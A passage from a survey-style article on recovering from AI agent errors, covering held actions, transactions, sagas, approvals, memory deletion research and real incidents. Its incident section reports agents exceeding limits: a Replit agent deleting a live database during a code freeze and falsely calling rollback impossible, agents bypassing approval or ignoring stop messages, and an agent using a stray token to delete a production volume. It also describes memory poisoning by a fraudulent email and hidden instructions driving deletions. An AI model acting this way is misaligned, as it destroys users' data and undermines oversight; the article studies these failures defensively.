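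Cordon protects only against harmful actions that pass through it and that its rules cover. A rule against outside emails changing a payee's account would catch the fraud on the first day, when the record still links the change to the email. Three weeks later, the payment is a new task and the agent takes the account number from its own note, so nothing about the payment looks suspicious unless the note records its source.

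Some actions can't be held in an outbox because the agent needs their results. An agent booking a trip has to know whether it got the flight before it chooses a hotel. Delaying an email to the hotel is easier, since the agent can continue knowing only that the email is queued.

### Transactions

Databases have long been able to group several changes into a *transaction*, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. This works across several systems only if each can guarantee that it will carry out its part, then wait for a final signal before doing so. Most mail servers and many web services can't do that.

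*Atomix* comes as close as it can without their cooperation. It carries out reversible actions immediately, with a compensating action ready, and holds irreversible ones. When the agent has finished a group of actions, Atomix closes the group and waits for any earlier work on the same resources. Each transaction $T$ has a place in the order, $e(T)$, and each resource $r$ has a counter, its *frontier*, which reaches $e(T)$ only when every earlier transaction involving $r$ has finished. $T$ can take effect once

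$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ reads or changes}$$

Suppose the clerk's correction of Brandt's account is transaction 41 and the next payment is transaction 42. The agent has already read the false account number, but the payment has to wait until the correction is finished. Atomix then detects that the number has changed, cancels the payment and makes the agent restart that step. Without the waiting rule, the payment could have gone out while the clerk was still making the correction.

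Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often different methods sent messages that should have been withheld because the surrounding task had failed or been cancelled. They tested each method on 500 such cases.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the steps | 200 |
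| Atomix | 0 |

Two older methods that also delay messages sent no unwanted ones either, but needed more code for each tool. All the methods delivered every message that should have gone out.

The advantage was much smaller for ordinary recovery. When 30% of tool calls failed at random in a set of customer service tasks, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restoring a checkpoint. The other methods each finished at most two.

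Atomix depends heavily on correct labels, as the third row of the first test shows. It also works only if every action passes through it and the surrounding software keeps the counters correctly. It can't make two irreversible actions a single step, because it has to release one before the other. If the payment goes out and the mail server then rejects the notice to the supplier, Atomix can only record that half the work is done. It also doesn't judge whether an action is wise, so without an additional check it would release a payment to the false account.

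### Sagas

When actions can't wait, software can prepare to offset them. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, a series of steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each paired with a compensating action $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system compensates the completed steps in reverse order:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_{j-1}, \; C_{j-1}, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents. In its example, the agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Cancelling also requires the booking numbers and cancellation terms, so the system stores these outside the model's context instead of relying on the model to recall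 them.

Chang and Geng tested the system on four planning problems, such as rescheduling a family dinner after a delayed flight. The system cancelled no real bookings, so the results are better evidence of its ability to plan than of its ability to undo actions.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that leaves less to the model. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and undoes each completed step. A developer can declare that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight", either in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. If nobody has declared this, a language model guesses which tool undoes which.

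In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. To succeed, the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC managed this in two of three runs, a repaired version of SagaLLM in one, and ordinary LangGraph agents in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three methods failed in every run. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a stronger model doesn't make compensation reliable.

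Two of RAC's design choices would be risky for the invoice agent. If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no lasting effects. That is wrong for sending email, which has no compensating action because nobody can undo it. A rollback could then end without an error even though the message is still in the fraudster's inbox. RAC also retries first, which is dangerous when a payment only appears to have failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a retry is safe only with evidence that the first attempt had no effect, or with protection against duplicates.

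There is little evidence from real failures to compare with these tests. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs from public collections, and in 92 of them no action had touched a shared or outside system.

### What compensation can't do

A refund doesn't return the world to the state before the payment. Between the payment $T$ and the compensation $C$, other people may have responded in some way $U$. Starting from a state $s$, the result is

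$$C(U(T(s)))$$

and $C$ was designed to offset $T$, not $U$. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, that supplier may ship goods before the company asks for its money back. If Brandt doesn't get paid, it may stop deliveries, and the company may lose a customer of its own. The later payment settles the debt but brings back neither the deliveries nor the customer.

Information is even harder to recover. The company can ask a recipient to delete an email, but it can't check whether the recipient has read, copied or forwarded it. An email confirming the new account also tells the fraudster that the trick worked. Trust can also be hard to recover, since Brandt may accept the late payment and still demand cash in advance from then on.

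Compensation can also fail, since a hotel may refuse to cancel a booking or a bank may reject a request to recall a payment. Even when it succeeds, others can see the original action before it is undone. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this for the reversible actions that Atomix carries out immediately, because Atomix can't hide a hotel booking from the hotel.

### Approval before the irreversible step

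If nobody can reverse or offset an action, the remaining choice is to have someone approve it first. In Cordon, an approval covers one action, one recipient and a limited time. A broader approval can authorise something the approver never considered.

Zheng and colleagues show how a rollback can let someone reuse an approval for a different action. In their scenario, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then returns the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the deletion service checked only that the approval was genuine, but never when the service kept its own list of used approvals, which the rollback couldn't change.

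Approval also takes people's time. Cordon requested it 45 times in 45 risky tasks, and when every request was granted, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. A preset policy answered those requests, so a manager who has to read an invoice would add much more time. If a company requires approval for every payment, the manager will probably start approving them without reading them.

Even careful checks can miss errors. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular fault. A manager who compares Brandt's invoice with the agent's note would make the same mistake, since both show the false account.

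The same paper cites a study of AI systems that approve payments, in which attackers could reliably fool the systems only through a shared source of evidence. Requiring independent sources was as safe as the best rule based on counting the systems' votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments rather than 7.4%. For the company, this suggests asking for approval only when a supplier's account changes, and having the approver call Brandt on a number that was on file before the email came.

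## Can a stored memory be found and removed?

A call to Brandt's old number can stop a payment, but the false account stays in the agent's memory. Anyone with access can delete the note on Brandt. It is harder to find everything the agent has since written from that note, often in different words.

### How one message becomes many memories

Most memory systems work in a loop. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes this loop for mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents. When new messages arrive, the software searches for similar stored memories and passes them to a language model along with the messages. The model then writes new memories, such as a fact, an update to an older fact or a summary of the session. The software stores each one with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that later searches can find it. Because the model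 receives old memories as input, it also derives new memories from them.

The invoice agent might read the fraudster's email on Monday and write its note on Brandt. On Friday it summarises the week's changes from its notes, and at the end of the month it uses that summary to update a profile of each supplier. The note, the summary and the profile now all derive from the email, but the agent didn't have the email in its context when it wrote the profile.

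Ameur and colleagues replayed 128 sessions of long conversations and had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open-weight model, store memories from them. It wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages. They had planted 35 secrets in the conversations, such as the code to an apartment door. The model copied 14 of the secrets exactly into at least one memory, and its memories mentioned the topics of 22. On a longer set of conversations, the larger Qwen2.5-7B copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly.

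Chatbots also write memories without being asked. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process called "dreaming" picks out useful information from a user's ChatGPT history. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated ones. A false fact could therefore end up in an otherwise correct entry.

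### What users and administrators can change

The main chatbots all let users see and delete at least some of what they have stored. The table covers Microsoft's workplace version, which the company described to administrators while the memory feature was still in preview.

| Product | What users can view and change | What happens when a user deletes a chat | How to switch memory off | What administrators can do |
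|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary and, in some versions, a list of saved memories; users can correct or delete both | Separately saved memories stay | Turning it off keeps past chats; another option also deletes what the summary shows | Manage some memory settings |
| Claude | Every saved topic; users can edit or delete each one | The memories stay | Pausing keeps the memories; resetting deletes them all | Turn memory off for everyone, which deletes all memories |
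| Gemini | Information that the user asked it to save; users can edit or delete it | The chat's activity record goes too | A switch for saved information | Work and school users can't delete or turn off activity themselves |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories, which users can delete | Saved memories stay; details inferred from chats go within seven days once all the chats containing them are gone | Saved memories stay but unused; inferred details go after 30 days | Turn memory off; search, export and delete a user's memories |

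None of these products offers one command that removes a fact from everywhere. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then to check the summary, other chats, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. Google tells users to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app by deleting every chat that contains it and disconnecting the app. If the clerk deletes a chatbot's memory of Brandt's new account but leaves the mailbox connected, the chatbot can read the fraudster's email again.

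Memories from a deleted Claude conversation now remain until the user deletes them separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In the older version of the feature, which some organisations still have, deleting a conversation also removes it from memory.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between deleting a record, suppressing a response and removing the record's influence on later actions. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button is a form of suppression, which reduces references to a fact but leaves its source in place. That may be enough for a user who is tired of hearing about an old hobby. It would be a poor remedy for false bank account details, which can affect a payment without the agent mentioning them.

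Users also can't always see everything that is stored. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details, and the list of sources below an answer may be incomplete. Claude, by contrast, shows all its saved topics. It does not store financial account numbers, so it would not save the fraudster's number, but it could still save a note that Brandt had changed banks.

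Administrators of Microsoft's Copilot can find and delete a single user's memories, but the owner of a Claude workspace can't view or edit individual memories in the settings, although exports of the organisation's data include them. Neither company logs individual changes to memory, so an investigator looking into a fraud could not use the logs to find out when a false memory appeared. Microsoft says an organisation's retention rules don't apply to Copilot's memory, so a rule that deletes chats after three months would not delete the memories made from them.

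A company that builds its own agent can edit the memory store directly, but it has to work out for itself which entries came from the email.

### Which messages depend on the deleted one?

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives a strict answer. A reply depends on a message if the model had that message in its context when it wrote the reply, or if it had another reply in its context that depends on the message. The *dependence set* of a message $m$ is therefore

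$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \;\cup \bigcup_{m' \,:\, m \,\in\, \text{context}(m')} \text{Dep}(m')$$

where $\text{context}(m')$ is the set of messages that the model received when it wrote $m'$. To delete $m$ correctly, the software has to remove everything in $\text{Dep}(m)$ and keep everything else.

Suppose the clerk believes the fraudster's email and tells the agent about the new account. To save space, the harness gives the model only the last five messages each time.

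| Message | Content | Messages in the model's context | Depends on message 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk gives Brandt's new account number | | It is message 1 |
| 2 | The agent confirms | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | The clerk asks what the company owes Brandt | | No |
| 4 | The agent gives the amount and the new account | 1 to 3 | Yes |
| 5 | The clerk asks for 19% of 8,200 | | No |
| 6 | The agent answers 1,558 | 1 to 5 | Yes |
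| 7 | The clerk asks for a payment reminder | | No |
| 8 | The agent writes a reminder with the new account | 3 to 7 | Yes, through 4 and 6 |

Message 1 was in the context for messages 2, 4 and 6. It had dropped out of the window by message 8, but messages 4 and 6 were still there, so the dependence set is {1, 2, 4, 6, 8}. A short window does not make the agent forget, because each reply can repeat the account number, which puts it in the context of later replies. The chain also doesn't end on its own, since message 10 will have message 8 in its context. After three weeks, every reply the agent has written will depend on message 1.

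The definition is strict enough to include message 6, which contains only the result of a sum, because the model could see the account number when it wrote that message. Ohrimenko's example of a sliding window leaves message 6 out, which doesn't follow from the definition. The smaller set {1, 2, 4, 8} is correct if the harness selects relevant messages instead of recent ones, and gives the model only message 5 when it writes message 6.

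The definition is also too narrow, because it covers only what the model writes. If the clerk had typed the account number again in message 7, that message would not be in the set. The software would have to find it by searching for text that resembles the deleted message.

### Asking a chatbot to forget

Ohrimenko tried to delete information from three commercial chatbots. After the user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it mentioned the fact in the next exchange. Copilot replied that it would not retain a fact, and the user removed the fact from the saved memories, but Copilot later referred to it because it was still in the chat. In Gemini, the user deleted the individual messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed where the user lived. These are single demonstrations, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

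The paper then describes a system called DeLLM, which keeps dependence sets small by retrieving as context at most five earlier messages that resemble each new question. DeLLM records which messages were in the model's context for each reply. When the user deletes something, it uses these records to remove every reply that depends on it.

Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with an ordinary agent that kept the whole conversation and had instructions to remove information on request. Both used small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano. In one test, a user shared ten personal facts and asked the system to remove one. The ordinary agent still answered 96% to 98.5% of questions about that fact, compared with 2.5% for DeLLM and between 1% and 1.7% for a model with no memory at all. DeLLM kept the other facts. In another test, gpt-5-nano with ordinary memory got better at answering questions about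 facts it had been asked to delete, rising from 89% before the requests to 95% after them. Ohrimenko suggests that each request repeated the fact, which moved it closer to the question.

Deleting by resemblance alone worked less well. With a loose threshold, the system still answered 9% of questions about deleted facts and could no longer answer 14% of the others. To match DeLLM, it had to delete so much that it could answer only about a quarter of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

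DeLLM's selective context made it less accurate on questions about long conversations between people. With gpt-4.1-nano, it answered 79% correctly, against 84% for a model given everything, and the gap with gpt-5-nano was similar. On a set of author biographies, however, it did better than full memory. A system given only five earlier messages could also miss an instruction that doesn't resemble the current question, such as a general ban on paying new accounts.

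### What an agent can still reveal after a deletion

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested one part of the behavioural guarantee directly: whether an agent still reveals a deleted secret. One agent receives a made-up secret, stores it, summarises its records and then has the original record deleted. A second agent goes through the same steps with a neutral message instead. A simple question, such as "What is my access code?", then tests both. If $R_i$ is 1 when the agent gives secret $i$ exactly and 0 otherwise, the effect of the exposure is

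$$\Delta\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i^{\text{exposed}} - R_i^{\text{never exposed}}\right)$$

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the agents revealed the deleted secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar names and wording. The agents that had never seen the secrets revealed none.

The secret survived because the summary was a separate record. In this experiment the "summary" was just the original records joined word for word, so the main result confirms that deleting a record does not delete its copies. When the agent stored no summary, deletion worked every time.

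In a second experiment, the researchers removed the complete copy of each secret from memory but left its three parts (a region, a word and a number) in separate records, along with the rule for combining them. A search for the full secret would have found nothing, but the agents still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the set of secrets. When the researchers also removed the number, no agent could give the full secret, but most still revealed the region and the word.

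Removing every summary or component recorded as coming from the deleted message reduced recovery to zero in all these tests. Saleh and colleagues call this an idealised upper limit because their records of origin were complete. In a real system, any unrecorded copy would remain.

The second experiment used three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-medium), and its percentages don't apply to current commercial systems. A stronger model would probably be better at combining scattered details, which would raise the risk, but real summaries leave out much of what the experiment's summaries copied, which would lower it. In one set, Qwen also gave the secret more often when it had the separate parts (82%) than when it had the complete string (54%), so the rates partly reflect how a model handles a particular prompt.

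The scoring could also hide a failure. When the prompt specified a different answer format from the one the scoring program checked for, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero, although about three quarters of their replies contained the secret. A company that tests its agent for the false account should search the full text of the replies.

Saleh and colleagues also tried a filter that stops the deleted secret from being saved to memory again. It blocked every attempt, but the agents could still reveal the secret from the summary. Such a filter is useful after a thorough deletion, because an agent that repeats a deleted fact may otherwise save it again. In one set, letting Qwen save the secret again raised the rate at which it repeated the secret in a new session from 84% to 100%. The filter compares exact text, so a paraphrase would get through.

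### Rebuilding what a deletion removes

Strict deletion can also remove a lot of useful memory. If the month-end profile covers 40 suppliers and depends on Brandt's email, strict deletion would remove the whole profile, including the other 39 entries, which the company wants to keep.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose taking everything that depends on the email out of use at once, then restoring what they can. The software rebuilds each summary, cached result or stored procedure from sources that are still valid, tests the new version, and returns it to service only if it passes and everything it relies on has been repaired too. Some items are expensive to rebuild and of little use, so the software selects a set that maximises

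$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\, x_i \qquad \text{with } x_i \leq x_j \text{ whenever item } i \text{ needs item } j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the software repairs item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the item's value, $c_i$ is the cost of repairing it, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. The condition prevents the software from restoring a profile before it restores the summary that the profile was built from.

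Zhao and colleagues examined six existing memory systems, including mem0, after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a change to a tool. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items were still available to the agent, and more than 92% of its later actions used outdated information. Both figures were zero with MemoRepair by design, because it first withdraws every affected item. This assumes a complete record of what each item was derived from.

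In the experiments, the software restored 22% of the items it could try to repair after deletions on a tool-use benchmark, and 5% on a long-term memory benchmark. After corrections, which gave it a replacement for the wrong source, it restored 45% and 33% respectively. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more and cost a third to three quarters more. For the false account, the company should therefore enter the right number as a correction instead of just deleting the wrong one.

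A more thorough method is to replay the agent's whole history without the email and keep the resulting memory. Ameur and colleagues point out that this uses a lot of resources and leaves the old data on disk. A replay also can't repeat three weeks of payments and telephone calls to see how the bank and the suppliers would have responded.

### Making deleted data unreadable

Sometimes a memory must be made unreadable to everyone, not just kept from the agent, for instance when the clerk has pasted an employee's medical record into the chat and privacy law requires its erasure. Ordinary deletion often leaves the data recoverable. A database may keep deleted rows in its free space, a search index may only mark an embedding as deleted, and backups keep everything. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that its delete function writes the memory's old text into a history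 table. An agent that never reads that table would behave as if the memory were gone, but anyone who opens the database can still find the text.

*Cryptographic erasure* avoids the search for copies. The software encrypts each item and destroys the key when someone deletes the item, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. A separate key for each item doesn't protect against derived memories, because the summary of a deleted message has its own key. In LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, the key of a derived memory $d$ depends on the keys of everything it came from:

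$$k_d = \text{KDF}\big(k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m}, F(S, t_d)\big)$$

KDF is a standard function for making new keys from old ones, $k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m}$ are the keys of the $m$ earlier items, and $F(S, t_d)$ is a value that the software calculates from a master secret $S$ and the memory's label $t_d$. To erase a message, the software changes $S$ so that it can never again produce the value for that message's label but still produces the values for all other labels. The keys of all the message's descendants then become impossible to calculate, and the software doesn't have to find those descendants.

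Ameur and colleagues erased the 35 messages with planted secrets and gave an attacker all the files and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets the attacker learned something about | Items erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 |
| A separate key for each item | 22 | 35 |
| LinEra, linking each memory to the three most similar items in view | 3 | 56 |
| LinEra, linking each memory to everything in view | 0 | 526 |

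The last two rows show the same choice as message 6 in the clerk's conversation. If the software guesses which items influenced a memory, it sometimes guesses wrong. If it counts everything the model saw as an influence, it misses none but also erases hundreds of memories that had little or nothing to do with the secrets.

How many depends on how much the model reads when it writes a memory. If someone erases a random share $p$ of all messages, a memory that draws on $f$ messages survives with a probability of about

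$$(1-p)^f$$

If each message has a 1% chance of being erased, a memory based on four messages survives 96% of the time and one based on 100 messages survives 37% of the time. When Qwen2.5-7B summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory drew on about 180 messages, and erasing 1% of the messages destroyed 73% of the memories. When it instead extracted facts from four messages at a time, erasing 1% of the messages destroyed 3.8% of the memories.

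With whole-session summaries, that loss halved the quality of the agent's answers. Having the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages restored the quality but required more calls to the model. Short windows avoid most of these extra calls, and with the smallest model they also gave better answers than whole sessions. But short windows also led to more copied secrets (68 of 71 with the larger model, compared with 60 for whole sessions), so a company that switches to them without recording where each memory came from may make its deletions less complete.

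LinEra can't erase information that also appears in another message, was copied out of the system before the deletion, or is already in the model's weights. It would also be the wrong tool for the Brandt fraud, because it would destroy the evidence. Ohrimenko notes that software can instead make messages unavailable to the model without deleting them. An investigator can still read the email and the notes made from it.

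All these methods except plain search and ordinary deletion depend on records that the software must make as it writes each memory. If the invoice agent has run for three weeks without making these records, the company can search for related notes, which may miss some, or discard every memory written since the email arrived.

### False and planted memories

The company could at least start from a known email. If the fraud goes unnoticed, nobody has a reason to delete anything, and a false memory may last as long as the store does. Microsoft keeps Copilot's saved memories until the user deletes them, and Claude's outlast the conversation they came from. Each new summary can also produce another copy of the false memory. An attacker who gets one sentence into memory therefore doesn't need access to any later session.

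Software that resolves conflicts between memories may make this worse. In *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that have changed from facts that were wrong and from pairs of facts that are true in different situations. They warn against always preferring the newest fact. Brandt's false account looks like an ordinary change, so a system that prefers newer facts would replace the right number with the wrong one, and may keep no copy of the old number for comparison.

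Rewriting can also remove the reasons for doubt. The agent's first note might read "According to an email, not yet confirmed, Brandt has a new account". In the weekly summary, this becomes "Brandt has changed banks", and the profile lists only the new number. Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but a stranger's unverified claim has become the company's own record. This loss of information about a source's limits, called *authority collapse*, is hard to detect afterwards because the number is the only false entry in the profile.

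A warning in the text of a note offers little protection because the next summary can drop it. The harness can instead store the source in a separate field that the model can't edit, and give each derived memory the lowest rank of anything the model saw when writing it. The profile would then rank no higher than the email, and the payment tool could refuse to act on it without confirmation. Large contexts also cause problems here, because if the model reads one outside email every time it writes a summary, every summary gets the lowest rank and the ranks no longer help anyone decide what to check.

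Attackers can also misuse deletion. Ohrimenko warns that if the model itself can call a delete function, instructions hidden in a document could make it remove genuine memories, such as the clerk's warning about Brandt. The paper recommends showing the user what the system is about to delete, including the dependent messages and the reason for each deletion, and asking for confirmation. The list would be short for one email, but after three weeks of summaries it could contain hundreds of entries, and few clerks would read them all.

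Xu and colleagues point out that if another firm runs the forecasting agent, that firm's word that the false account number is gone does not verify the removal. The company could ask the agent which account Brandt uses, and a wrong answer would prove that the false number is still there. But a correct answer would not show what the agent's other notes contain.

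## How well has recovery worked in real use?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers choose the fault and can check whether the system recovered. Evidence from real use is patchier. It consists of bug reports, company statements and accounts by people who lost data, and few people report successful recoveries.

### A survey of 50 systems

Hapuarachchi's study is the broadest collection of such evidence and covers public sources up to 9 November 2026. It includes 38 products (26 coding agents and 12 open-source platforms for running agents, such as OpenHands and n8n) and 12 research systems, including Atomix and RAC.

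For each system, Hapuarachchi looked for eight ways of preventing or repairing damage and graded the strongest evidence for each:

- Level 0: the search found nothing.
- Level 1: the documentation describes the mechanism.
- Level 2: an example, test or tutorial demonstrates it.
- Level 3: a paper or benchmark measures how well it works.
- Level 4: an identifiable user reports relying on it in a real run.

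All but two of the 38 products had at least one report at level 4. Of the 128 level 4 reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. The outcome of the other 10 is unclear.

| Mechanism | Real-use reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Trace logs | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
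| Retries, automatic checks and sandboxes together | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation | 0 | 0 |

The checkpoint reports include 13 failures and 13 partial recoveries. In the partial recoveries, the session typically resumed without its settings, or resumed only after the user deleted leftover lock files.

Human approval has a mixed record, with nine failures. Some users stopped an agent stuck in a loop, but others found that the agent had bypassed the approval step or that they had approved too much. A Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" on a stalled package installation, and the agent then deleted the user's home folders. Interruption can also fail. OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's emails after she messaged it to stop.

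None of the 38 products offers compensation, meaning follow-up actions that counteract what an agent has done in outside systems. Langflow and Letta come closest, but they only clean up their own records when a later step fails. Three of the 12 research systems have compensation that has been tested, and the 12 have 56 stated recovery guarantees among them. Hapuarachchi, who also co-wrote the RAC paper, found no public evidence that any of these guarantees had held in real operation. A company that wants its invoice agent to request refunds automatically will therefore probably have to build this itself.

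### Why these are not failure rates

For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is issues on GitHub, where many software projects collect bug reports. People file issues when something breaks, so it would be wrong to conclude that rollback fails 14 times out of 15.

Suppose a product's users roll back 10,000 times and 100 of those rollbacks fail. If users report one in ten failures and one in 10,000 successes, the public record will contain ten failures and about one success. About 90% of the reported rollbacks will be failures, even though only 1% of all rollbacks failed.

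The study also counts at most one report per product and mechanism, so a fault that thousands of people encounter counts the same as a rare accident. Some of the grading is uncertain too. Two AI models graded the sources separately and agreed on the level in 298 of 400 cases. AI agents then settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi was the only person to check every final grade.

The reports can still show how recovery goes wrong, because one well-documented case proves that a fault exists. The absence of compensation is also informative because it depends on what products offer, not on who complains. The comparison between mechanisms is weaker evidence. The reports include no failures of trace logs, but a log only provides information, and people rarely file a bug report when reading a log doesn't help them.

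### Replit and the rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent then told him that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

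Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored his data, Landymore reports in *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted at the time, already said that a rollback included database changes.

Lemkin called the agent's claim a lie. A wrong guess seems at least as likely, because SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit's apps, typically keeps their history for up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent for longer than that, the history needed for a rollback might have been gone. He told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the claim.

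Replit responded by giving the agent access to its documentation and separating the development database from the live one. At the time of the accident, apps used a single database for both, which exposed the live data to the agent but also allowed an ordinary rollback to restore it.

That has since changed. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint never affects the live database, which has its own recovery function. By default, users can restore the database to any second of the past seven days, and some plans allow 28. A company that discovered a fraud after three weeks, as Brandt's customer did, would need the 28-day period. To keep the legitimate entries made since the fraud, it could view the old data without restoring anything, look up Brandt's original account number and correct only that entry.

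### PocketOS and backups within the agent's reach

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held PocketOS's live database.

The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in a post that ETC Maryland, another hosting firm, reproduced. The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. Railway stored each volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost with the database. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old.

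PocketOS restored that copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up in the past three months had no account in the restored database, but Stripe, the payment service, was still charging them.

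More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The company keeps off-site disaster backups for all its customers, even those who have not set up their own. The deletion had also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, so the provider's own software gave a misleading picture of what was recoverable.

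Railway already guarded against such accidents in its dashboard, where it waited 48 hours before removing the data from a deleted volume. But the agent sent its request through the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, and now also delays deleting the backups.

A later case shows that recovery can depend on how the data was deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, had lost a business's bookings and financial records to a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. The thread doesn't mention an AI agent. The customer cited the PocketOS rescue and asked for the same help. The reply pinned as the solution explained that Railway can recover a deleted volume but can't reverse a command run inside a working database unless the customer has made backups.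 The customer began trying to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes.

PocketOS was therefore lucky in how its agent deleted the data. If the agent had emptied the tables but left the volume in place, Railway might not have been able to help.

Like PocketOS's agent, Alexey Grigorev's agent could reach the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how it erased two and a half years of a website's records along with the recovery snapshots. A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete it with any credentials it holds or might find. It is hard to check which credentials an agent might find, since PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file.

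### A deleted home directory

On 26 August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot posted that Claude had tested a sandbox by running a deletion command on his home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. "The sandbox didn't work. It's all gone," he wrote in the post, which Campbell (2026) shared as a screenshot.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Guillemot asked Claude Fable to write a script to deal with the many temporary files his agents left behind. The script would confine each agent to its own temporary folder and empty the folder afterwards. Fable started a second copy of itself to check the script for dangers. Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and switched to older models, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8, which ran the test that deleted Guillemot's files. He lost 700 gigabytes,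 including a week's work.

He doesn't mention a backup or any recovery in his post. Lemkin and Crane both stored their data with companies that kept older versions or copies. A personal computer doesn't have that protection unless its owner sets it up.

An agent can also do this kind of damage while trying to repair something. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to undo an earlier error, deleted a user's home directory because it mistook it for a temporary backup. Letting an agent clean up right after a mistake is risky because it may still misunderstand which files are where.

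### Undo that destroys other work

Recovery functions can also cause losses. Hapuarachchi describes a case involving Aider, a coding agent that saves versions of a project's files in Git. A user ran Aider's undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost some of their own work, because they had not yet saved it in Git. According to Aider's *Git integration*, the agent guards against this by saving any changes not yet in Git as a separate version before it edits the file.

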